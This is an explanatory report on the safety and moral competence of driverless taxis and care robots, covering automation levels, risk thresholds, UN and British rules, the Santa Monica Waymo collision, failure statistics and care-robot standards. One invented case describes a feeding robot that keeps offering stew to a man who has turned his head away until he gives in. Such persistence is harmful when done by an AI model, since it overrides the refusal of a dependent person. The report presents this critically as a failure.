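# Self-driving vehicles and care robots: the reliability and moral competence their roles require

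## The two jobs and what each asks of whoever does it

Self-driving vehicles are cars, vans and trucks that can steer, accelerate and brake in traffic on their own. Care robots help look after old, ill or disabled people by doing physical work, watching over them or keeping them company. A mistake in either job can injure or kill someone, and both jobs come with duties. A driver has to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, even if the passenger is late. A care worker may not force food on a man who has shut his mouth. Whether a machine is good enough for either job therefore depends partly on how rarely it causes harm and partly on whether it fulfils those duties, including in situations that nobody described to it beforehand.

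### How a car drives itself

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while engaged. Engineers usually break its work into four steps: sensing, predicting, planning and acting.

A self-driving car first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras pick up colours, signs and brake lights. Radar measures how fast things are moving, and lidar measures how far away they are by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Software merges these signals into one picture, in which each nearby object has a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist". Many driverless taxis also match that picture against a detailed stored map to locate the car far more precisely than satellite navigation can.

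Then the software predicts what other road users will do over the next few seconds. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van may brake or swing out around it, and the software assigns a probability to each. To plan the vehicle's path, it scores many candidates, with penalties for a likely collision, breaking a traffic rule, braking hard and making little progress. It picks the path with the lowest total penalty. The steering, brakes and motor follow that path for a fraction of a second, and the cycle starts again with fresh data.

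Engineers build a driver's duties into the scoring. If cars ought to leave cyclists room, an engineer has to turn "room" into a penalty or a hard limit and decide how to weigh it against crossing a solid line. *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나* (설, 2026) describes an industry shift from separate modules for perception, judgement and control towards "end-to-end" systems, in which AI goes from sensor data to driving commands in one connected process. Hyundai plans to put one into production cars in late 2029. Such a system learns road manners largely from examples in its training data, which makes it harder for an engineer to find where they are encoded.

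### Levels and operating conditions

The usual scale of driving automation is set out in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It has six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a driver must keep watching and be ready to take over at any moment, as with General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions, without human supervision. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Level 3, where a person may stop watching but must take over on request, is very rare on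 the road, and Level 5, driving under all conditions, does not exist yet.

Strictly speaking, a level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 a minute later, when the driver switches the feature off. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only briefly. SAE International also assigns roles according to how a system is designed to divide the work, regardless of what people do in practice. No one in a Level 4 taxi has the job of driving, but a person using adaptive cruise control is still the driver and neglects that job if they stop watching the road.

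The "set conditions" are the system's operating conditions: the roads, weather, speeds and areas in which it is designed to work. Engineers call them the "operational design domain", which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. The most visible of these conditions is the boundary of the service area on a taxi company's map. When Waymo opened in Las Vegas in September 2026, it at first served only the area around the main strip (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). The following month it added nearly 250 square miles across five markets, extending its Los Angeles zone to Torrance and allowing Nashville riders to get to the zoo (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Operating conditions can also be narrowed, as in November 2026, when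 Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides throughout the United States after California's motor vehicle department barred them in that state.

Driverless taxis are now ordinary transport inside these boundaries. Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Two weeks later 설 put the figure at 15, with more than 500,000 rides a week. In California alone, state data show that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla runs cars with nobody at the wheel in parts of Texas and Florida, but the "Full Self-Driving" feature it sells to car owners still needs a driver to supervise it. China's largest service, Baidu's Apollo Go, operates in more than ten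 Chinese cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan, and has operated in Dubai since March 2026 (吳, 2026, *機器人計程車全球競速*).

### Four kinds of care robot

Care robots vary more than self-driving vehicles. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the international safety standard for personal care robots, focuses on three types: mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. These types suit machines that move things or people, but a bed sensor or a talking tabletop companion doesn't clearly fit any of them. Sorting the machines by the help they give is more useful here.

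Physical assistants lift, feed or steady people. One example is Fuji Corporation's Hug, a Japanese machine for care homes. A seated person leans forward onto a padded support, and the machine raises them so that a carer can turn them towards a wheelchair or toilet.

Mobile helpers move around a home to fetch and carry things or give reminders. Stretch 4, from the Californian company Hello Robot, is a wheeled pole with a telescoping gripper, and it costs nearly $30,000. It can bring a water bottle and hold it while the person drinks through a straw. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a visit to a couple in New Hampshire who have one through a university laboratory and call it Robbie. It reminds Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia, to eat, drink, exercise and take his medicine. Humanoid robots are still far from useful in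 most homes, and one that trips could fall on a person who cannot get out of the way.

Monitors detect signs of trouble and call someone. The most common is the bed sensor, which can alert staff when a resident gets up at night. Monitors seem to be much more widely used than lifting devices. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that 66.7% of Japanese residential care facilities use a bed sensor every day and 9.1% use a transfer aid, even though transfer aids are better subsidized.

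Social robots help only by interacting with people, through conversation, prompting or comfort. One example is ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop robot for older people. Japanese shops sell many more for the general public, such as Casio's pet-like Moflin, one of the comfort robots described in The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026).

These kinds of robot overlap. Stretch is a mobile helper when it brings the water and a social robot when it asks Brian Marquis whether he would like to exercise now.

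### What the roles demand

A role obligation is a duty a person has because of their job. If an old man is still in bed at noon because the care worker due at nine didn't come, the care worker has failed him, but a passer-by who notices him through a window does nothing wrong by walking on.

A taxi driver serves a paying passenger, usually for less than an hour, and may never see them again. Many of the people endangered by bad driving are outside the taxi: pedestrians, cyclists, and the occupants of other cars. This is even more true of driverless taxis. Waymo's taxis now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, Hubbard reports, so on those miles everyone at risk is someone the taxi is not serving.

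A care worker looks after one person, or the residents of one corridor, for months or years, and much of the work happens at the bedside and in the bathroom. Few other people are at risk, and the worker knows most of them by name, such as the wife who will try to lift her husband alone if nobody comes, or the resident in the next room.

The law sets most of the things a driver must never do, and these rules protect people from physical harm. A driver may not drive drunk, pass a stopped school bus or leave the scene of a crash. The prohibitions on a care worker also protect the autonomy and privacy of the person being cared for. A care worker must not hit the person, tie them to a chair because the shift is short of staff, slip a sedative into their tea or tell the neighbours about their incontinence.

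The two jobs differ even more in how much discretion they require. A driver chooses a route, lets another car merge, and now and then decides whether to cross a solid line to get round a delivery van. The traffic code covers most other decisions. A care worker has to judge whether to press a woman to bathe when she has refused for the third day running, and what to tell her when she asks where her dead husband is. Rules help with such questions only up to a point, because a good answer depends on knowing her.

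Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can owe a duty, but we can set that question aside here because what people are owed doesn't depend on the answer. A child getting off a school bus has the same claim to have a car stop whether a person or a machine is driving it.

It can be unclear who holds the role. Under the SAE levels, it is at least clear who has to be watching, but nothing so definite applies to the flat in New Hampshire. Brenda Marquis, who looks after her husband from a motorized wheelchair, can now leave him with the robot while she buys groceries or plays mahjong. "Robbie's gonna take care of him," she told O'Brien, which suggests that she thinks she has handed the job over. The robot follows a programmed protocol of reminders, and its prompt to wash starts only after her husband has walked into the bathroom. The design leaves nearly everything except the prompting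 to a human being, so if care roles were assigned the way SAE assigns driving roles, she would probably still be the carer while she was out.

### Reliability, safety and moral competence

People often confuse three qualities that a machine in either job might have. Reliability means consistently doing the task as specified. Safety means not causing unacceptable harm. Moral competence is the set of abilities needed to recognise, weigh, act on and talk about moral norms. A norm is a written or unwritten rule about what one should or should not do in a given situation.

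A machine can easily have reliability or safety without the other. A lifting robot that fails to start is useless, though it hurts nobody. One that lifts at the same speed every time is reliable, but it is dangerous if that speed is too fast for a person with brittle bones.

Defining safety also requires a judgement about which harms are unacceptable. ISO requires manufacturers to eliminate risks or reduce them "to an acceptable level", but according to the same standard, no exhaustive and internationally recognised data existed when it was published on how hard a robot may bump into a person before it causes pain or injury. Road safety has firmer numbers. IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did. That is evidence about safety, but it doesn't show how the cars treat people in encounters that end without a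 crash.

Two invented cases show how a machine can be reliable and still lack moral competence.

A driverless taxi takes an 84-year-old man to a clinic on a January evening. It stops in a legal space two metres from the point he chose, waits until he has closed the door and drives away, as it has done on thousands of other trips. The company records a completed ride. But the clinic is dark, and a notice on the door gives a new address. A decent taxi driver would have seen the unlit windows and asked the man whether he wanted to stay in the warm car while he rang someone.

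In a care home, a feeding robot brings a spoonful of stew to a resident's lips every thirty seconds, never spilling or pushing. After six spoonfuls he turns his head away. The robot waits, as it should, but then keeps offering the spoon until he gives in and finishes the bowl. The records show a full meal. A care worker would have taken the turned head as a refusal and stopped, or at least wondered whether he was full, in pain or tired of stew.

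These two failures can be fixed by adding rules to the specification, which a reliable machine would then follow: the taxi checks for lit windows, and three refusals end the meal. But each rule covers a situation that someone has already thought of, and a refused spoon can mean many things that call for different responses. If a specification could list them all, moral competence would just be reliability with a very long specification. Whether it can, or whether a machine could learn to manage without the list, is an open question in both fields.

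A simpler option is to give the machine less to decide, because the moral competence it needs depends on how much of the job's discretion it takes over. 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*, watched a robot in Japan shake out a T-shirt and spread it on the floor. The person in charge explained that the developers want robots to take on the tasks that care staff need not do themselves. A laundry robot needs to be reliable and reasonably safe, but it needs hardly any moral competence. Operating conditions can also limit what a self-driving taxi has to decide, by keeping it off the roads and out of the weather that its designers do not trust it to handle.

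### Consent and dependence

The two jobs are useful to compare because the people at risk are in such different positions. A taxi passenger chooses to get in, but a pedestrian on a crossing cannot opt out of the risk from passing cars and has to rely on regulators to limit it. Still, her exposure to any one car lasts seconds, she can usually step back, and if it hits her there will probably be a record, because the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021.

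The person in care may well have agreed to the robot, or a relative may have agreed for them. But they depend on its help every day, and many cannot check whether it is working properly or complain if it isn't. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say that the robot frightened them, and may not remember it by the time anyone asks. The user of a Level 2 car is expected to supervise it, which a person in care often cannot do with a robot.

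The contrast has exceptions. Taxis also carry dependent people, and their operators try to attract them. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a company announcement and so hardly neutral, the board chair of a Florida organisation for blind people calls transportation "the number one barrier for their independence" and welcomes the cars for that reason. A blind rider alone in a driverless taxi cannot see whether it has stopped at the right door. Conversely, Brian Marquis can answer the care robot's questions with a yes or a no, and he told O'Brien that its reminders to wash had almost set him free.

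## How low the risk must be, and how to show that it is

Regulators and manufacturers disagree about how much risk a machine may pose to a pedestrian or a care home resident, and about what evidence shows that the risk stays under that limit.

### Four thresholds

The least demanding threshold is to be safer than the average driver. In the 2013 figures that researchers often use, that means causing fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. But the average includes people who drive drunk, drive too fast or look at their phones. A car only slightly safer than average would therefore pose a risk somewhere between that of a drunk driver and a sober one, and few people would hire a driver who posed that much risk.

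The competent and careful driver standard requires an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person would. This excludes drunk drivers from the comparison, but it also leaves no existing crash rate to compare against, because nobody keeps crash statistics for competent and careful people as a group. Someone has to decide which real drivers count, or describe how an imaginary good driver would behave.

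A third threshold, freedom from unreasonable risk, doesn't refer to human drivers, so it can cover dangers that no human driver poses, such as a car that drives well but locks its doors when the battery catches fire. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, points out that "unreasonable risk" is already part of the legal definition of vehicle safety in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, mostly decides what counts as unreasonable when it investigates a defect, after the vehicles are on the road.

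The fourth, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British health and safety law. Whoever creates a risk has to keep reducing it until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. There is no fixed level of risk to reach. A lifting robot that bruises one resident a year may well be safer than human carers, but it still fails this test if a cheap pad would prevent the bruise.

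### What the UN and British rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving, with nearly the same technical content but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. It falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country can choose to turn into law. It falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Both regulations cover systems from SAE Level 3 upwards.

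Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027.

The central principle of the draft rules combines two of the four thresholds: an ADS must not pose an unreasonable safety risk, and it must drive no worse than a competent and careful person would, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes several more specific duties, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it must aim to reduce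 the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. The draft sets no maximum crash rate or other numerical performance threshold. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

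A manufacturer has to show that its system matches a hypothetical competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text for the official guidance, which treats this driver as a "general concept" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may compare the system's outcomes with those of a reference driver, such as a computer model of an alert person or a set of data on real drivers. Or they may describe how a careful driver behaves, for example beside a row of parked cars, and check that the system does the same. The text does not treat either approach as better.

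One argument for this freedom is that a slow shuttle and a motorway truck need different comparisons, and careful driving in Naples may look different from careful driving in Oslo. But it also means that two companies can meet the same standard by comparing their vehicles with very different drivers. Consumer Reports told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria, because manufacturers need criteria to certify against and the agency needs criteria it can check. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain's delegation later identified a related problem in the regulation itself, which has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

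Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same imaginary driver. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim matters if, for example, each car drives carefully but thousands of them stop in awkward places and push cyclists into traffic. Ben Gardner, a lawyer at the firm Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to shape technical approval in Britain, while the Act adds its own authorisation, licensing and supervision (*UN Automated Driving Regulation*, 2026). Much of the secondary legislation was still to come when Gardner wrote in July 2026.

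According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Chinese representative said in January that China's national rules would build on the global template and add more detailed provisions. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the template into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance, with public comments open until July 2027.

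### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The crash is a good test of the thresholds because applying them seems to lead to different conclusions.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate, has published a preliminary account based partly on video, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to this account, the taxi had just let a passenger out in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The taxi, which was doing 17 mph, braked, and its front right corner struck her. She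 fell, then walked to the kerb.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, so the taxi was not speeding when it reached her. But a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet back, and a car going 17 mph covers that distance in under two seconds.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact at under 6 mph. It adds that, in the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The NTSB's account so far gives no impact speed or probable cause.

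An average driver would probably not have done better. Waymo's model assumes someone who is watching the road, and plenty of drivers outside a school are looking for a parking space or at a phone. Many would also have been going faster. By Waymo's figures, the taxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 253 (289 minus 36). Under constant braking, that square falls by the same amount with every metre. As a rough estimate, a driver at the legal 25 mph who braked as hard as the taxi over the same distance would therefore still have been going about 19 mph on reaching her.

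Comparing the taxi with a careful driver is harder, because the result depends on when the comparison starts. Waymo's comparison starts when the girl comes into view, and from then on the taxi's quick reactions are an advantage. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, starts earlier. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent person would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of the school drop-off or by taking another street. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

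The same calculation roughly supports him. The car stops before it reaches the girl if the square of its speed when it starts braking is below 253, which means a speed below about 15.9 mph. So at 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet back, the taxi would have stopped short of her, assuming that she appeared at the same distance ahead of the car and that Waymo's rounded speeds are right. A human with slower reactions would have had to approach even more slowly, as careful parents presumably do there every morning.

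What the driver could see beforehand also matters. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the agency's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and reports that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB says the SUV was waiting in a queue at a stop sign. Either scene would give a driver some warning, though double-parked cars beside a school are perhaps a more obvious one. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

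NHTSA is asking whether the taxi used "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children around. That is close to asking whether the risk was unreasonable, and it also covers how the taxi drove before the girl appeared. "As low as reasonably practicable" gives the clearest answer of the four. Slowing to 10 or 12 mph past a school at drop-off time adds a few seconds to a trip, and letting passengers out round the corner adds a short walk. If such easy measures would have prevented the collision, the risk was higher than it needed to be, however well the taxi compared with a human who had taken no precautions either.

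On the evidence so far, the taxi probably did better than an average driver but worse than a careful one. The comparison with a careful driver could change if the investigators find that nothing in the street gave a driver reason to slow down.

The dispute goes beyond this crash, because regulators have to decide how to treat collisions that look unavoidable once they have begun. One drafting proposal for the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop listing a collision as an example of failing the requirements, on the grounds that some collisions, such as those with road users who appear suddenly, cannot be avoided. That reasoning is fair to a car hit from behind at a red light. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that when a child steps out near a school, calling the crash unavoidable can be unconvincing once one considers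 how a careful driver would have reacted to the risk in the surroundings.

A test can also overlook anticipation if it compares the vehicle with a reference driver that doesn't anticipate. Some of the driver models that regulators use can only do nothing or, once a danger is identifiable, brake fully, so they never slow down as a precaution beside a queue of parents' cars. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) found a similar gap in a draft of the EU's rules, which required anticipatory behaviour but did not explicitly include it in the assessment.

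### Is a better average enough?

The strongest argument for a low threshold is that waiting for safer cars could lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared putting automated cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tested these policies under many assumptions about how fast the technology would spread and improve. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

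In their model, early deployment saves lives in two ways. If automated cars drive a tenth of the miles in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year and are 10% safer than average, they prevent about 400 deaths in the first year. Driving those miles also improves the cars, so the 90% improvement arrives sooner than if they had stayed on test tracks. A country that waits for near-perfect cars loses those 400 lives each year and may also get such cars later.

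The conclusion assumes that driving in real traffic is what makes the cars better, and that early crashes don't turn the public against them. The second assumption looks doubtful. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that the robotaxi company Cruise had to shut down operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although Cruise claimed a dramatic overall safety advantage based on its data. Consumer Reports found in December 2024 that 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones, while 3% wanted looser ones.

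*AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, also reproduces a moral objection based on a comparison with medicine: a company testing a cancer drug cannot excuse a death in its trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is imperfect because patients in a trial have agreed to take part and pedestrians have not, but that difference makes the objection stronger. Schneier finds both sides compelling.

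In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe problems that an average can hide, including the transfer of risk from one group to another. In a hypothetical city, 100 people die on the roads each year, 90 in cars and 10 on foot. After automated cars arrive, the toll falls to 80, with 60 deaths in cars and 20 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths have doubled, and many of those pedestrians never ride in the new cars. People who would call this change a success might feel differently if all the additional pedestrians killed were wheelchair users.

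Another problem is negligent driving, which Autonomous Vehicle International defines as decisions that would count as reckless or unreasonable if a human made them. A surgeon who operates drunk has done wrong, however many patients they saved before. By the same reasoning, a car that drives past a stopped school bus has failed the children getting off, even if its crash rate is a tenth of the human average.

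The two sides can largely be reconciled. Kalra and Groves address when a country should allow automated cars on its roads, while Koopman and Widen address what other requirements the cars must meet once they are there. A regulator could admit cars that are modestly safer than average and still order a company to fix a known fault within days, or to keep its cars away from schools until the fault is fixed.

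### The statistics of rare failures

Whichever threshold a regulator picks, someone has to show that the machine meets it, which is hard when the failures that matter are rare.

Suppose that a machine fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the machine has a clean record, the largest plausible p is the one that would make such a record only 5% likely:

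(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

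Even a fleet that is safer than the average driver may have a death within 275 million miles. The chance of driving that far without one is 5% for a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver, 22% for one twice as safe, and 74% for one ten times as safe. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The careful driver standard requires more driving still. If careful drivers kill half as often as average ones, both distances double.

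Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. At 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the rate Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet needs fewer than 4 million injury-free miles to show that its own rate is no higher. Driverless taxis passed that distance long ago, so their operators can publish firm comparisons for injuries well before they can for deaths. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car might avoid nearly all the common minor collisions and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

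The same calculation applies in a care home. If sixty residents each need four assisted transfers a day, such as from bed to wheelchair, the home carries out 87,600 transfers a year. A lifting robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time would fail in about 88 of them. Many of those failures might be harmless, such as the robot failing to start, but even a few falls would be a serious problem, since a fall can break an old person's hip.

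| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless transfers needed | Time in a home with 240 transfers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 3 years and 5 months |

Small trials show very little about failures of this kind. Fifty transfers without a fall are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, which in this home would mean about 14 failures a day. Nobody expects the robot to fail that often, but confidence that it won't has to be based on something other than the fifty transfers.

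It is also generous to assume that the trials are independent. Fifty transfers of the same five cooperative residents do not test the robot on someone who panics halfway up or whose leg goes into spasm. Failures tend to cluster, because a worn strap that slips once will probably slip again. Cars have the same problem when most of their miles come from a few familiar streets in good weather.

### What a software update does to the evidence

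The rule of three assumes that the machine stays the same throughout the trials, but companies often change their software to improve the cars. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a good statistical record may not last if an update introduces a major safety problem. The record may also not hold after a company adds new sensors or service areas.

If the manufacturer updates the care home's lifting robot every three months, each version makes about 21,900 transfers before it is replaced. Three months without a failure would then rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 7,300. Even after ten years without a failure, no single version would have made enough transfers to show that its failure rate was anywhere near as low as 1 in 100,000.

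Discarding all the earlier evidence after an update would be too strict. If the update only changes the colour of the screen, the old transfers still count. If it changes how fast the arm rises, they still provide some evidence about the battery and the straps, but little about bruising. Engineers therefore try to work out which parts of the behaviour an update could have affected, and they rerun old tests to check whether anything has got worse.

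This is harder with the end-to-end systems that some car makers are moving to, because retraining one large network could alter its behaviour almost anywhere. In October 2026 Japan presented the UN's working group with a plan for dealing with such systems, citing limited visibility into their decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. The same month the Netherlands suggested that regulators supervise how companies train, test and change their AI, so that they would not have to approve each updated model afresh. GlobalAutoRegs lists both papers. The Dutch approach is practical for a company that updates every few weeks, but the public would have to trust the process that produced a version when nobody has much evidence about the version itself.

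### Safety cases

Mileage alone cannot prove that a system is safe enough, so developers and regulators have turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman (2024) adds that the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and sound", and contrasts it with the popular idea of proving safety through brute-force testing. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims branching below it, and a piece of evidence at the end of each branch.

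For a driverless taxi in Santa Monica, the top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the city's streets by day. One claim below it would be that the car protects children near schools. A more specific claim below that, which engineers can test, would be that the car drives slowly enough at drop-off time to stop for a child who steps out between standing vehicles.

Engineers would probably start with simulation. A computer can run the scene a million times, with a taller SUV, a wetter road or a faster child. But a simulation contains only what the programmers put in, and its brakes and sensors may work better than real ones. So engineers repeat some of the runs on a test track with a child-sized dummy and compare the stopping distances. Tests on public roads then show how often such scenes occur and reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate, such as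 a parent waving the taxi through. Because each method makes up for a weakness in another, the UN rules require all three, and they also require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible.

After launch, monitoring tests whether the argument was right. The Santa Monica collision is evidence against the claim about stopping, and a company with a safety case like this one would have to change either the car or the claim. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends building the argument alongside the system from the start and revising it as the system changes. It works through an example about safe operation at the edge of a vehicle's operating conditions. According to the paper, collecting the documents that standards call for used to be enough for driver assistance but is not enough for automated driving.

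Regulators are also looking at near misses, because waiting for crashes is a slow and harmful way to learn. The European Commission tested several warning signs on a collection of American driving recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best was the distance to the vehicle in front. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it ranked the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is useful for spotting a fleet that has started to follow too closely, but it would not have helped in Santa Monica, where the danger came from the side.

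An obvious weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it want to sell the product. They choose the claims, and they may not think of the one that matters. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority reviews the case before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, where manufacturers certify themselves, Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could turn into "unreviewed self-attestations" and wants independent experts to check them. It also wants companies to report whether the car was outside its operating conditions, whether anyone gave it remote assistance, and how many miles were driven with the system engaged, because it says crash counts without miles cannot support an informed judgement.

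### How the care robot standard works

Care robots have no benchmark equivalent to the competent and careful driver. ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, covers a list of hazards one at a time and doesn't compare the robot with a human carer. It excludes medical devices, toys and anything faster than 20 km/h, so it doesn't cover some of the machines in care homes.

ISO is revising the standard. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will widen the scope to service robots in homes and businesses. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting approval, and the 2014 edition was still current.

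A draft from 2024 shows the method by giving three kinds of measure for most hazards, followed by checks that the measures work. If a lifting robot could trap a resident's arm against a bed rail, the manufacturer should first try to remove the danger by changing the design, perhaps with a rounder frame or a motor too weak to crush an arm. The manufacturer should then add safeguards, such as a sensor that stops the lift on contact. Instructions come last, because a warning in a manual works only if a tired carer remembers it.

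The draft also sets a grade of reliability for each safeguard, based on how severe the injury could be, how likely the dangerous situation is and whether the person could avoid it. The third factor matters greatly for frail people. A healthy adult can pull an arm out of the way, but a man paralysed on one side may not even feel the rail. A common grade in robotics, performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running. Engineers show that a safeguard meets this grade by calculating from the failure rates of its components and the way the circuits back each other up, rather than by watching a robot. The calculation covers sensor breakdowns but not errors made while a sensor is working, such as misidentifying an arm as a blanket.

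It is also hard to decide how much force a robot may use when it has to touch someone, for example to lift them. The 2014 edition was written without agreed injury data. The revision has separate clauses on collisions, intended contact and control of force. Any single limit will be hard to apply in care, because a push that a healthy volunteer barely notices may bruise someone on blood thinners.

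The main criticism of the standard is that it has no test for how a robot deals with a frail person over time. The 2024 draft covers mental stress and autonomous decisions as well as bruises and trapped arms, but none of its headings covers refusal or confusion about what the machine is. The feeding robot that kept offering stew to a man who had turned his head away could stay within every force limit, since it never pushed. To test for that failure, testers would have to observe residents over many meals and agree on what counts as a refusal, including from people who can no longer speak.

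## The safety record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have a long enough record to compare with that of human drivers, but nearly all the usable evidence is about one company, Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The reliability of these percentages depends mainly on the human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers in comparable places and vehicles.

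### How to compare taxis with human drivers

Comparing the crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers requires crash and mileage totals for both. The comparison is difficult because the two sets of records are kept differently.

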